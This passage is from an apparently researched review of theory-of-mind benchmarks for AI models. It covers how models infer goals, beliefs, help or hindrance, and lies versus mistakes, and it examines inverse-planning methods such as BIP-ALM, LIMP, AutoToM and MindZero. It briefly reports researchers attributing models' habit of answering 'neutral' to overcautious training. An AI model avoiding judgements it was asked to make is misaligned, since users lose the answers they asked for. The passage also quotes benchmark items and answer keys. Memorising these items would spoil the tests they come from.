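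Jin and colleagues' program uses small language models to estimate how likely each action is for a person with a given goal and belief. With video and text, it scored 16.0% on type 2.3 questions using GPT-J and 29.3% using LLaMA 2. Training the language models on simulated behaviour, without example questions, raised these scores to 56.0% and 72.0%. Before training, the models apparently gave too low a probability to a person taking an object they want before closing the door. This is a rule of the simulator, which the models could learn from the simulated behaviour.

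Even the trained program gave little weight to a person leaving an object behind. In one scene, a woman opens an oven that contains a plate, then closes it without taking the plate. The program estimated that these two actions were 1.32 times as likely if she wanted a salmon as if she wanted the plate. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wanted the salmon is only 57%. Under the planner's rule, she would have taken the plate if she wanted it, so the ratio should be far higher.

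### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could settle much of this by making small changes to Mary's text and asking the same question each time.

| Addition to Mary's text | What a large rise in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| She sees the chips | The model had not registered what she learned by opening the door |
| Her hands are empty when she closes the door | The model had assumed that she took the chips |
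| She walks on to the third cabinet, which holds neither object | The model had taken the closed door for the end of a successful search |

If none of the additions helped, the best remaining explanation would be that the model treats the contents of an opened container as the goal, whatever the person does next. The experiment would also need a version in which Mary takes the chips out. The correct answer would then be "chips", so a model that had learned to avoid the object in the cabinet would fail. The researchers could also ask what, if anything, Mary is carrying before they ask about her goal. When she leaves the chips in the cabinet, the correct answer is "nothing", and a model that answers "the chips" has misread the scene.

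Yi and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but their records change several things at once. After each action, the record lists everything the person has seen. The model also gets a list of possible actions that separates grabbing an object from opening and closing a container, so it can tell that the person saw the chips and didn't take them. With these records, accuracy across all goal questions rose from 43.5% to 85.7% for GPT-4o and from 51.5% to 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Claude's belief score barely changed. Models can evidently make most of these inferences when given the facts, but the result doesn't show which fact they had been missing.

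### Could the answer key be wrong?

The answer key is worth checking when models from several developers agree on an answer it marks wrong, but the evidence mostly supports the key. On every sampled question, a majority of people agreed with it. Yi and colleagues criticise what the test measures but accept its interpretation of cases like Mary's.

The answer key is also consistent. Qian and colleagues wrote a program that answers questions using fixed rules instead of a language model. One rule is that a person who looks in a container and keeps searching has ruled out what is inside. The program answered 548 of the 600 MMToM-QA questions correctly (91.33%). Even if it got all 300 belief questions right, it must have answered at least 248 of the 300 goal questions correctly (82.7%). The researchers refined their rules by studying the test questions, though not the answers, so the score doesn't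 measure general ability, but it does show that a few regularities account for most of the answer key.

Those regularities come from a simulated character, and real people behave less regularly. Jin and colleagues' extra test set partly addresses this, because three people controlled the character. GPT-4V still got only two of the set's 15 opened-and-closed questions right, so the planner's odd habits don't fully explain the error. However, the researchers generated the correct answers to these questions by the same method as before.

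### When the question states a belief

Scores on Type 2.2 questions have changed most since 2024. In one example, Mark is walking towards a cabinet and the model is told that he thinks there is no water glass inside, so the correct answer is the other object, a cupcake. GPT-4V answered this type of question correctly only 26.7% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90.67%, about the same as people (91.7%).

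In its old error, GPT-4V may simply have picked the object that the question had just mentioned. Mark's cabinet does contain a water glass, but a confusion of belief with fact seems less likely because GPT-4V scored exactly the same when it had only the video and couldn't know what was in the closed cabinet. Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4's text-only score from 42.7% to 5.3%.

Gemini's improvement is hard to interpret because the correct answer to these questions is always the object that the stated belief doesn't mention. The model may have understood that Mark wouldn't look for a water glass where he thinks there is none, or it may have treated "he thinks there isn't a water glass" as a reason to reject any answer containing "water glass". A version in which Mark thinks there *is* a water glass in the cabinet would distinguish these explanations.

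### Where is the person heading?

In type 2.4, one of the two objects is further along the person's path. To see this, a solver needs to know which way the person is facing and where the furniture is.

Written descriptions include little information about the layout of a room or the direction a person is heading. William's text numbers the kitchen cabinets from left to right but doesn't give the position of the dishwasher, which he could be heading for. Gemini scored 68.00% from event traces, about the same as people scored from the text alone (68.3%). Its remaining errors may therefore come from missing information as much as from poor reasoning. A fair test would add a floor plan and the person's direction to the trace, or give the model the video.

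Better reasoning procedures help less here than with Mary's kind of question. With Liao and colleagues' PIP-ToM, Gemini answered 98.67% of the opened-and-closed questions correctly but 81.33% of those about future paths. Qian and colleagues also found that their method was weak on future actions. Jin and colleagues point out that their program reasons about lists of objects and actions, while a path depends on continuous positions and directions.

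However, the questions may not always test what they are meant to. In William's question, the intended clue is the dish bowl in the dishwasher ahead of him. According to the full text, the dishwasher also holds a wine glass, the other option, so his direction favours neither.

That leaves the wine glass in the first cabinet, which he has just shut. This is the same kind of evidence as Mary's chips, except that he is already walking to his next cabinet when the clip ends. If many questions of this type are similar, Gemini's 68.00% is further evidence that the model does better when a person is visibly still searching, but only weak evidence that it can follow a path through a room.

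## Can models tell help from hindrance, and a lie from a mistake?

In 2024, multimodal models could often infer what a speaker in MuMA-ToM believed, but they were poor at judging whether she meant to help. By 2026, GPT-5.4 answered most questions of both kinds correctly, although it worked from written event traces instead of video.

Shi and colleagues reported these scores for 2024:

| Solver | Belief | Social goal | Belief of goal |
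|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9% | 43.9% | 46.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 93.6% | 37.2% | 27.5% |
| VideoLlama 2 7B | 70.1% | 45.6% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 70.2% | 43.2% | 17.9% |

Random guessing would score 33.3% on average, and usually between 28% and 39% on 300 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 20 points below people on belief, 40 below on belief of goal and 50 below on social goal. LLaVA 1.6 34B came within about five points of people on belief, but it did no better than guessing on social goal and slightly worse than guessing on belief of goal.

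VideoLlama 2 had the best social-goal score of the eight multimodal models, at 45.6%. Guessing between helping and hindering would score higher if the indifferent option is never correct. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help much. It lowered GPT-4o's social-goal score from 39.6% to 33.6%. It raised LLaVA 1.6 34B's to 46.1% but lowered that model's belief-of-goal score to 19.4%.

### Jessica, Michael and the beer

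In one social-goal question, Michael asks where the beer is, and Jessica sends him to the fridge, which has none. The solver must assume that Jessica knows what is in the fridge and choose the least likely of three explanations: she was trying to help Michael find the beer, trying to keep him from finding it, or indifferent. Helping is the least likely, because if Jessica wanted to help and knew the fridge had no beer, she wouldn't have sent him there.

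Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that hindering was the least likely, and gave a reason for its view of each option:

- **Hindering:** Jessica waits in the living room and "makes no attempt to stop him" when Michael goes to the kitchen, so she seems content for him to find the beer.
- **Indifference:** This is possible, because she never states that she wants him to find it and shows no disappointment "when he finds it".
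- **Helping:** This is the most likely, because she told him where the beer was when he asked, which made it easier to find.

Shi and colleagues conclude that Gemini counts any answer to a question as help, even a false one. Gemini's explanation supports this conclusion, and also suggests that the model checked for hindering in what Jessica did after she spoke. She doesn't block Michael's way, but she doesn't need to, because her lie has already sent him to the wrong place. The explanation also never mentions the premise that Jessica knows what is in the fridge, even though this premise shows that she lied rather than made a mistake.

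Gemini picked helping as the most likely explanation and correctly chose its opposite as the least likely, so the word "least" didn't cause this error. A visual error may have contributed, since Michael finds no beer in the fridge. But in the question about Mary and the carrot, Gemini wrote that it hadn't seen the rest of the search, and it also called the speaker helpful because her reply was direct and relevant.

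However, treating every answer as help can't explain all the errors. If half the scenes show helping, as the balanced design implies, a model that always assumed the speaker was helping would score about 50%. All eight models scored lower, so they must also have misjudged some speakers who were helping.

Liao and colleagues describe another way a program can mistake a lie for help. In their example, Mary sends Michael to the fridge for a carrot, despite having evidence that there is none in it. If a program adds her claim that the carrot is in the fridge to its list of facts, and then checks her directions against that list, they look correct and she looks helpful.

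A model gets the same score whichever error it makes. Also asking where the carrot really is would help distinguish these errors, because a model that had believed Mary would name the fridge.

### One wrong answer, two explanations

It is reasonable to expect someone who answers a question to be trying to help. Knowing when to give up that expectation is difficult, and a calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on.

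Suppose that 95% of people who answer Michael want to help him and 5% want to hinder him. Suppose also that a helper who hasn't checked the fridge wrongly sends him there 10% of the time, while a hinderer does so a third of the time. Michael finds no beer. The two explanations then compare as follows:

honest mistake: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

lie: 0.05 × 0.33 ≈ 0.017

An honest mistake is more than five times as likely as a lie. Now add the premise that the speaker knows what is in the fridge. A helper would send Michael there only through a slip of the tongue, say one time in a thousand:

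slip by a helper: 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001

A lie is now about 17 times as likely as a mistake. Jessica's reply and the failed search are the same in both cases, and only her knowledge has changed. A model that judges her by her tone, or by the fact that she answered, leaves out her knowledge, which is all that separates the lie from the mistake.

MuMA-ToM's questions always include a premise that helps a model make this distinction. The social-goal questions state that the speaker knows where the object is or isn't, and the belief questions state whether she meant to help. Shi and colleagues write that models often fail to distinguish deliberate hindering from failed attempts to help, but their questions measure only whether a model can use a premise that rules out one of the two.

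A direct test would omit the premise and show the evidence for it in the video. In one version, Jessica would open the fridge and see no beer before Michael asks. In the other, she would see a beer and leave the room, and someone else would take it. She would give Michael the same reply in both versions, and he would find no beer. A model would fail if it called her a liar both times or helpful both times.

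### Questions that assume a hinderer

The same difficulty appears in the belief questions. According to Shi and colleagues, most models could identify a speaker's belief when the question assumed she was helping, but consistently struggled when it assumed she was hindering. A model can take a helper's belief straight from the dialogue because she believes what she says, but this doesn't work for a hinderer, who believes something else.

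Shi and colleagues give no separate scores for questions about helpers and hinderers, but the total scores limit how large the gap can be. If the questions are split evenly, Gemini 1.5 Pro got at least about 58% of the hinderer questions right, and LLaVA 1.6 34B got at least 87% right. Each minimum assumes that the model answered every helper question correctly.

The wording is also a problem. In the example about Mary and the beer, the question assumes that she is hindering John and asks where she was *least* likely to think the beer was, whereas a question about a helper would ask where she was *most* likely to think it was. If all the belief questions follow this pattern, every question about a hinderer also has the harder wording, and a low score could come from either the hindering or the wording.

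The two errors can even cancel out. Mary said that the beer was on the coffee table, which is also the correct answer:

| What the model takes into account | Where it thinks Mary was least likely to believe the beer was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| That she is hindering, and "least" | Coffee table | Right |
| "Least" only | Cabinet or fridge | Wrong |
| That she is hindering only | Cabinet or fridge | Wrong |
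| Neither | Coffee table | Right |

A model that ignores both Mary's intention and the word "least" does as well as one that understands both. This could be how LLaVA 1.6 34B scored so well on the belief questions. A yes-or-no question, such as "Did Mary believe there was a beer on the coffee table?", would avoid the problem.

One result does suggest that hindering itself is the difficulty. Shi and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, inside their program LIMP to judge whether a character with a given belief and intention was likely to say or do something. The model never had to process the word "least", yet LIMP scored only 23.4% on social goals, which is below chance. When the researchers examined the errors, they found that the model couldn't understand the idea of hindering. The finding may not extend to larger models.

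### Sarah means well

Belief-of-goal questions also require inferring what one person thinks another wants. In one example, David puts a book on the desk, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. The correct option is that Sarah thought David wanted it on the coffee table and moved it to help him.

To accept this answer, a model has to distinguish where David wants the book, where Sarah *thinks* he wants it, and what she is trying to do for him. David's action suggests he wanted it on the desk. If so, Sarah has undone his work while trying to help.

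The first wrong option is that Sarah knew David wanted the book on the desk and moved it to help him. A model may choose this if it attributes to Sarah information it has just read in the text, which would be perspective leakage. Shi and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether Sarah knows that David put the book there. The other wrong option is that she thought he wanted it on the coffee table and moved it there to hinder him. A model might choose this because undoing someone's work usually looks like hindering.

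Shi and colleagues don't show any model's answer to this question, so it is unclear which mistake is more common. In half of the belief-of-goal questions, the correct answer involves a false belief about the other person's goal. A model that always chose answers in which people understand each other's goals would score at most 50%. No multimodal model scored above 46.9% in 2024, which is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it. LLaVA 1.6 13B scored 17.9%, which is so far below chance that something in the wrong options must have led it to choose them.

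### What had improved by 2026

Liao and colleagues gave newer models the same three types of question, with event traces in place of the videos.

| Solver | What it received | Belief | Social goal | Belief of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 test | Video frames and text | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o, 2026 test | Event trace | 85.33% | 57.00% | 48.33% |
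| GPT-5.4 | Event trace | 89.67% | 84.67% | 82.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Event trace | 65.33% | 53.33% | 26.33% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Event trace | 51.00% | 46.33% | 46.00% |

On event traces, GPT-5.4 scored 28 points higher than GPT-4o on social goal and 34 points higher on belief of goal, but only four points higher on belief.

GPT-5.4 scored 84.67% on the social-goal questions, getting 46 of 300 wrong, so it can't have been treating every speaker as helpful. Again assuming an even split between helpers and hinderers, it must have recognised at least 69% of the hinderers, even if it judged every helper correctly. Its 82.00% on belief of goal is low but within the margin of error of the human score.

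GPT-5.4 answered 89.67% of the belief questions in MuMA-ToM correctly, compared with 98% in MMToM-QA, although people do about equally well on both. The model has to infer what someone believes from where they search in MMToM-QA, but usually from something they say in MuMA-ToM, which may be a lie. That could explain the lower score, although the tests differ in other ways too.

The smaller models still had the old problems. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.33% on social goals, close to what it would get by assuming that everyone was helping. It scored 26.33% on belief of goal. Guessing would produce a score that low less than 1% of the time, so the model probably made some consistent mistake.

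These results don't show that GPT-5.4 can recognise a lie in a video, because the event traces put the characters' searches into words.

GPT-4o scored about 17 points higher on both belief and social goals when given event traces instead of video frames, but only four points higher on belief of goal, a difference that could be chance. Poor vision was therefore probably not its main problem with cases like Sarah's. The 17-point gains can't be attributed entirely to the traces, because the prompts also differed and the model version may have too.

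### Is it judging intentions or outcomes?

A model could also score high on social goals by using the shortcut that Qian and colleagues built into their program, which counts correct directions as helping and wrong ones as hindering. If GPT-5.4 had picked up the same rule, it would do well on the test but treat honest mistakes as lies.

Changing the question's premise would show whether a model judges by the outcome. If the question stated that Jessica *believed* there was beer in the fridge, the failed search would no longer be evidence that she was hindering Michael, but a model that judged by the outcome would still answer that she was.

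Liao and colleagues looked at this issue in the 30 social-goal questions they had set aside from their audit, which PIP-ToM got right only with its record of who saw what. In 12 of the 30, the wrong answer matched what happened in the scene. For example, the program chose hindering after a search failed. All 12 questions asked for the least likely intention.

This pattern follows from how the questions work, so it doesn't show that the word "least" makes a program judge by outcomes. In questions about the *most* likely intention, the option that matches the outcome is correct, so choosing it is never an error.

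In the 12 errors, the program may have missed the word "least" and named the most likely intention, or it may have taken the word into account but misjudged the speaker, as Gemini did with Jessica. Gemini's answer about the beer would also count as matching the outcome, since Michael's search failed and Gemini chose hindering, but its explanation describes Jessica as helping. A matching answer is therefore poor evidence that a solver judged by the outcome. Liao and colleagues also warn against reading these matches as a simple bias towards the facts.

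Some of the 30 cases may also be noise. PIP-ToM scored 84.33% on social goals in its full form and 84.67% without the record, so the reduced version must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Many of the 30 may therefore be questions on which the program's answer changes easily. PIP-ToM is also much more elaborate than GPT-4o alone, so its errors may not resemble those of a model answering directly.

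Asking every question twice, once with each wording, would distinguish between the two explanations. If a model named the same intention both times, it would have overlooked the word, whereas opposite answers, both wrong, would mean it had misjudged the speaker.

### Lies in filmed games

The liars in MuMA-ToM lie only by giving a false location, but people and models also deceive through their actions. In *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models played a 3D version of the game *Among Us*, and deceptive actions, such as pretending to do a task, contributed more to winning than deceptive speech.

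Recordings of people playing such games come closer to testing whether a model can tell a lie from a mistake. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,360 statements from games of *One Night Ultimate Werewolf*, in which players hide their roles and try to work out who the werewolves are. The researchers labelled each statement true, false or neutral according to what the speaker knew at the time, so a mistake doesn't count as a lie. Questions, guesses and opinions count as neutral. The models received each statement with an image, audio, the conversation so far and the rules, but not the players' roles.

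Twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, did badly on the statements that were either true or false. GPT-4o labelled 27.6% of them correctly in one set of games and 28.6% in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.0% and 28.6%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored below 5% on both. Guessing at random between "true" and "false" would give 50%, but these models often answered "neutral".

In its mistake about Jessica, Gemini judged a speaker too favourably, whereas most of these models avoided judging the speaker at all. Kang and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models overcautious, but they don't compare models with and without it. Three of the smaller models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did seem too ready to accept statements as true. In the first set of games, they correctly identified many true statements but no false ones.

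For GPT-4o-mini, at least, the other players' earlier dialogue mattered more than the picture. Without that dialogue, the model's accuracy on these statements fell from 39.4% to 13.4%. Adding a video frame to the text barely changed accuracy, which was 38.6%.

In *MISID*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on recordings of other strategy games. Nine video models averaged 45.34% at deciding whether someone had lied, and the best scored 53.88%. In the full dataset, 55% of the statements are truthful, so always answering "truth" would probably have done better. But these scores are imprecise. Most are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each model judged only about 26 cases. With so few cases, a score near 50% could be off by almost 20 points either way.

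Lin and colleagues also report that when a player's words conflicted with the video, the models often relied on the words and described things that weren't in the video. They don't give a rate, but this could explain why, in MuMA-ToM, Gemini reported that Michael took the wine from the bathroom cabinet, since Sarah had lied and said it was there.

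## Does reasoning backwards from behaviour to motive help?

Asking models to reason step by step did little to improve their answers on the household tests. Shi and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" between the question and the answer options, and GPT-4o's accuracy on MuMA-ToM fell from 50.6% to 45.2%. Of the eight multimodal models they tested, four gained at most 1.8 points and four lost up to 8.3. Jin and colleagues tried a similar instruction on MMToM-QA. GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 45.7%, while the accuracy of GPT-4, which was given only text, fell from 48.0% to 44.7%.

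The other approach is to train the model on more household video. This lowered VideoLlama 2's score on MuMA-ToM from 51.1% to 37.3% and left Video-LLaMA 2 at chance on MMToM-QA. But both models were trained to describe rooms and actions, not to infer what anyone believed or wanted, so a different kind of training might still help.

Some newer models do benefit from thinking for longer. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a written version of MMToM-QA that combines the information from the video and the text. GPT-5.2 scored 65.0% when it answered immediately and 73.5% with extended reasoning. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored 54.5% without extended reasoning and 54.0% with it, although the reasoning took about 33 times as much computation.

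The methods that raised scores most in 2024 ask a model how likely Jessica would be to send Kevin to the wrong cabinet if she wanted to help him, and how likely if she wanted to hinder him, rather than asking why she sent him there. A program then works out which motive best explains her behaviour.

### Planning in reverse

Planning goes from what a person wants and believes to what she does. For example, someone who wants wine and thinks it is in the fridge will probably open the fridge. Inverse planning infers a person's goals and beliefs from her actions. The observer considers several combinations of goal and belief, works out what a person with each combination would probably do, and favours the ones that best predict what she did.

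Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out this approach in 2009, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. It assumes that people act rationally (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *AutoToM*), which here means only that they choose actions that suit their goals, given what they believe. Opening a fridge with no wine in it is rational for someone who wants wine and thinks there is some inside, so the approach can handle false beliefs. A 2017 paper by Baker and others applied the approach to beliefs, desires and perceptions together.

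Tomer Ullman and colleagues extended the idea to social goals in *Help or Hinder* (2009). To judge whether one character is helping another, an observer also has to consider what the first character thinks the second is trying to do. According to Shi and colleagues, such programs inferred mental states robustly, but they relied on hand-built planners and worked only in simple settings such as two-dimensional grids.

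The calculation behind all these methods is Bayes' rule:

P(mental state | behaviour) ∝ P(mental state) × P(action 1 | mental state) × P(action 2 | mental state) × … × P(utterance 1 | mental state) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the *prior*, the probability of the mental state before the observer has seen anything. Each of the other terms is a *likelihood*, the probability that a person in that mental state would do or say what she did, given what had happened up to then. The observer calculates this product for each candidate mental state, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

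The more an action's likelihood differs between hypotheses, the more it affects the result. An action that is equally likely under every hypothesis, such as walking into the kitchen, has no effect.

### Jessica's advice in numbers

Suppose an observer thinks Jessica probably knows what is in the bedroom cabinet, and at first considers her three possible social goals equally likely. The likelihoods below, which are invented for illustration, are the chances that she would send Kevin to a cabinet with no magazine in it.

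| Jessica's social goal | Prior | Likelihood of her advice | Prior × likelihood | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 5.9% |
| To hinder | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 70.6% |
| To act independently | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 23.5% |

Dividing each product by their sum, about 0.283, gives the last column. The probability that Jessica wants to hinder is about 71% because her advice is 12 times as likely if she wants to hinder as if she wants to help.

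If Kevin comes back and Jessica sends him to a second wrong place, the observer multiplies by the same likelihoods again, which raises the probability of hindering to 89%.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. An observer who starts out 90% sure that Jessica is helpful, and gives each alternative 5%, would still think helping the most likely motive after one piece of bad advice, at 53% compared with 35% for hindering.

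The observer can do all this without recognising a lie directly. The hard part is estimating the likelihoods, which describe what a person with each motive would probably do. A conventional planner can calculate them in a grid world, but the calculation becomes very slow in a home with hundreds of objects and people who talk, so the household methods use language models to estimate them.

### BIP-ALM: one person and her search

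Jin and colleagues built the first of these programs, BIP-ALM, for MMToM-QA. The name stands for Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models. To answer a question, it goes through six steps:

1. It converts each video frame into a map of the room and lists simple facts, such as which objects are inside or close to others and which containers are open.
2. GPT-4 converts the text into facts of the same form, such as *In(apple, fridge)*, and turns the question's two options into two hypotheses about the person's goal and belief.
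3. The program merges both sets of facts into one history of the home and the person's actions.
4. It estimates what she believed at each moment. At first, every location is equally likely, and the program updates the possibilities as she looks around.
5. A small language model estimates how likely each of her actions was under each hypothesis.
6. The program multiplies the likelihoods and picks the hypothesis with the larger product.

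Steps 4 and 5 treat the person's search as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of someone who has to act without seeing everything. She has a goal, sees part of the home, holds probabilities about the rest, and chooses actions on that basis. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action for a given goal and belief. In BIP-ALM, the language model serves as the policy.

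In the question about Elizabeth and the microwave, which GPT-4 got wrong, the program estimated that she was 1.82 times as likely to open the door if she thought there was a water glass inside than if she didn't. With equal priors, this puts the probability of that belief at about 65%, a modest margin in favour of the right answer. The program compares what Elizabeth would do under each belief, so the microwave's actual contents don't determine its answer.

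The program also avoids making the language model reason about a negative belief. It represents the belief that there is no glass in the microwave by deleting the microwave from the list of places where Elizabeth thinks a glass might be.

Jin and colleagues trained the language model to predict a person's next action from the state of the home and the person's goal and belief, using 20,000 examples from the simulated training videos. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. With LLaMA 2 as the language model, BIP-ALM scored 76.7% on MMToM-QA, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4V. On false beliefs, it scored 68%, compared with 13% for GPT-4V.

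The text-only results show how much of the improvement came from the procedure and how much from the training.

| How the language model was used | GPT-J | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the questions directly | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| Inside BIP-ALM, without extra training | 61.0% | 60.5% |
| Inside BIP-ALM, after training on simulated behaviour | 71.7% | 70.5% |

For both models, the procedure added about ten points and the training another ten. (The comparison for the procedure isn't perfectly fair, because GPT-4 had already converted the text into facts for BIP-ALM.) So training on household activity can help a lot when the model learns to predict actions from goals and beliefs. The video models were trained to describe what was on the screen, which gave them no practice at making such predictions.

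To check whether BIP-ALM had only learned how the simulator's planner behaves, Jin and colleagues tested it on 120 questions about characters controlled by people, in two apartments that were new to it. It scored 77.0%, about the same as on the main test, while GPT-4V scored 48.9%.

BIP-ALM did much worse with two people in the home. It scored 33.9% on MuMA-ToM, which is chance level, even though Shi and colleagues gave it written descriptions of the complete scenes. They point out that the program models only one person's beliefs and goals. It cannot represent that Jessica wants to hinder Kevin, or that Sarah has misunderstood what David wants.

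### LIMP: two people and what they say

Shi and colleagues' own program, LIMP, adds these missing elements. It first uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe the video and GPT-4o to combine the description with the text. It represents everything in ordinary language, so it doesn't need hand-designed symbols or extra training.

GPT-4o then turns each answer option into a hypothesis with three parts: what the person believes about the home, what her social goal is, and what she thinks the other person wants. One hypothesis would be that Jessica believes there is no magazine in the cabinet, wants to hinder Kevin, and thinks he is looking for a magazine.

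At each step of the scene, LIMP gives GPT-4o the hypothesis and everything that has happened so far, and asks whether the person's next action or utterance is "Likely" or "Unlikely". LIMP then uses the probability that GPT-4o assigns to "Likely" as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

In one example, a character has just put a potato in the fridge, and the hypothesis is that she wants to hinder the other person. GPT-4o judges that, if so, she would be likely to walk towards the table but unlikely to tell the other person where the potato is. Her honest reply is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, while her walk to the table is barely evidence either way.

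This is a rough substitute for a true likelihood. The probabilities of all the things a person might say next should add up to 100%, but GPT-4o could rate dozens of different replies "Likely". Shi and colleagues chose this method because GPT-4o doesn't report the probability of an arbitrary sentence. The method still raised GPT-4o's score considerably.

| Set-up on MuMA-ToM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
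| GPT-4o with video frames and text | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o with the true actions | 53.2% |
| LIMP without inverse planning | 55.3% |
| LIMP | 76.6% |
| LIMP with Llama 3.1 8B making the likelihood estimates | 33.0% |

LIMP scored 93.4% on belief, 67.7% on social goal and 68.7% on belief of goal. GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 28 points lower on social goal and 24 points lower on belief of goal. People still scored well above LIMP on both.

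### Is a lie easier to produce than to detect?

Shi and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that language models are better at predicting behaviour from goals and beliefs than at the reverse, and that inverse planning needs only the first ability. For example, a model can easily write a lie for a character who wants to hinder someone and knows where the beer is, but it has much more trouble working out from the finished conversation that she lied.

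The results in the table are consistent with this. Without inverse planning, LIMP still had its merged record of the scene but scored only 55.3%, so the record explains little of the gain. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't correctly model how hinderers behave, and LIMP's score with it shows that inverse planning can't make up for that failure.

But LIMP only has GPT-4o judge whether a given motive and reply fit together, which is closer to recognising a lie than to writing one. It also makes the task easier by spelling out what the character believes and wants, and by splitting one hard question into many small ones. A program can then handle "least likely" by choosing the option with the lowest score, so GPT-4o can't overlook the word "least". Any of these could account for part of the 21-point difference.

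A cleaner experiment would use the same scenes for both tasks. GPT-4o would write the reply a hinderer would give, then separately judge whether a given reply was meant to help or hinder. If it wrote good lies for the scenes where it failed to detect them, that would directly support the explanation.

MindZero, a later method described below, provides some indirect support. It uses Qwen3-235B only to judge how well actions fit a goal or belief, and those judgements were good enough to train a much smaller model to 77.8% on MMToM-QA. Qwen3-235B itself scored 54.5% when answering directly.

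### AutoToM: choosing what to reason about

BIP-ALM and LIMP each use a fixed list of mental states, which their designers chose to suit one test. AutoToM (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is designed to choose the relevant mental states for each question. At first, it considers only the smallest set that might be enough and the person's last action. A language model proposes possible values for each mental state and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and the program then applies Bayes' rule.

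If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state, such as a belief or a goal. If this doesn't help enough, it goes back one more step in time. It decides when to stop by calculating

usefulness = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

The first term rewards confidence and the second penalises complexity. The program stops once the result reaches −0.693 (minus the natural logarithm of 2), which is the score for a coin toss between two options before the complexity penalty. With three mental variables, the program must assign a probability of about two-thirds to one of two options before it stops.

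In one example, Mark has looked in the stove and all four kitchen cabinets and is about to open the microwave. AutoToM has to judge whether he thinks there is salmon in the microwave, assuming he wants some. It uses only the last of the 23 recorded steps. A man who wants salmon would be unlikely to open the microwave if he thought there was none inside, so the program puts the probability that he expects to find it at 99.8%. The entropy is 0.014 and the penalty is 0.06, which gives a score of −0.074. This is well above the threshold, so the program does not use the earlier steps.

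In the February 2025 version of the paper, AutoToM with GPT-4o scored 75.50% on MMToM-QA and 81.44% on MuMA-ToM. Given the same written information, GPT-4o alone scored 44.00% and 63.55%. The largest gains on MuMA-ToM were on social-goal questions, from 57.00% to 77.00%, and belief-of-goal questions, from 48.33% to 79.00%.

The 2026 comparison by Liao and colleagues lists the same GPT-4o scores to the second decimal place, so its figures probably come from this earlier experiment. The scores also make LIMP's improvement look smaller. GPT-4o alone reached 63.55% from the kind of merged record that LIMP uses, while LIMP without inverse planning reached 55.3%. LIMP's gain is 13 points over the first figure and 21 over the second.

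AutoToM's main drawback is how much computation it needs. A question that GPT-4o can answer in one request takes AutoToM an average of 31 requests on MMToM-QA and 35 on MuMA-ToM, with about 14,000 tokens in each case. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested simpler versions to see what the extra computation achieves.

| Version of AutoToM | MMToM-QA | Requests per question | MuMA-ToM | Requests per question |
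|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 75.50% | 31 | 81.44% | 35 |
| Last step only | 74.33% | 13 | 78.33% | 28 |
| All steps | 76.50% | 117 | 79.33% | 43 |
| Same one-person model for every question | 79.83% | 41 | 50.78% | 42 |

On MMToM-QA, using every step took nine times as many requests as using the last one and added only two points, which could be chance. Choosing the right mental states to model mattered much more. A model with one person's goal, beliefs and observations was the best choice for MMToM-QA but lowered AutoToM's score on MuMA-ToM by 31 points. This supports Shi and colleagues' explanation of why BIP-ALM failed there.

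Another 2025 method, a scalable Bayesian planner, comes from a separate team whose first author is also named Zhang. Liao and colleagues describe it as a response to the same problem, the heavy computation that inference over many steps requires.

### MindZero: doing the work in advance

MindZero (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, ICML 2026) moves the computationally demanding part of inverse planning into training. The model learns to give the result without going through the calculation for each new question.

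During training, the model sees what a person has done and proposes several explanations, with a probability for each. Nobody tells it what the person was really thinking. It earns a reward that depends on how well its explanations account for the person's actions:

reward = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | explanation i) + log P(explanation i)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

qᵢ is the probability the model gives to explanation *i*, and Σ sums over all explanations. The first part rewards explanations that fit the actions and are plausible in themselves. The second part is the entropy of the model's answer, so it rewards spreading probability across several explanations.

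The numbers for Jessica show how the two parts work together, although MindZero doesn't cover scenes with two people reasoning about each other. With natural logarithms, a model that put all its probability on hindering would get a reward of −1.61, and one that split it equally among the three social goals would get −1.71. The highest possible reward, −1.26, goes to a model that answers 5.9%, 70.6% and 23.5%, the same probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. The reward therefore trains the model to state the right degree of uncertainty as well as the best explanation.

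For the household questions, Qwen3-235B estimated both the likelihoods and the plausibility of each explanation. Training used four high-end graphics processors for the model and four more for Qwen3-235B. After training, answering a question takes about as much computation as it does with the untrained model. The table shows accuracy on the written version of MMToM-QA.

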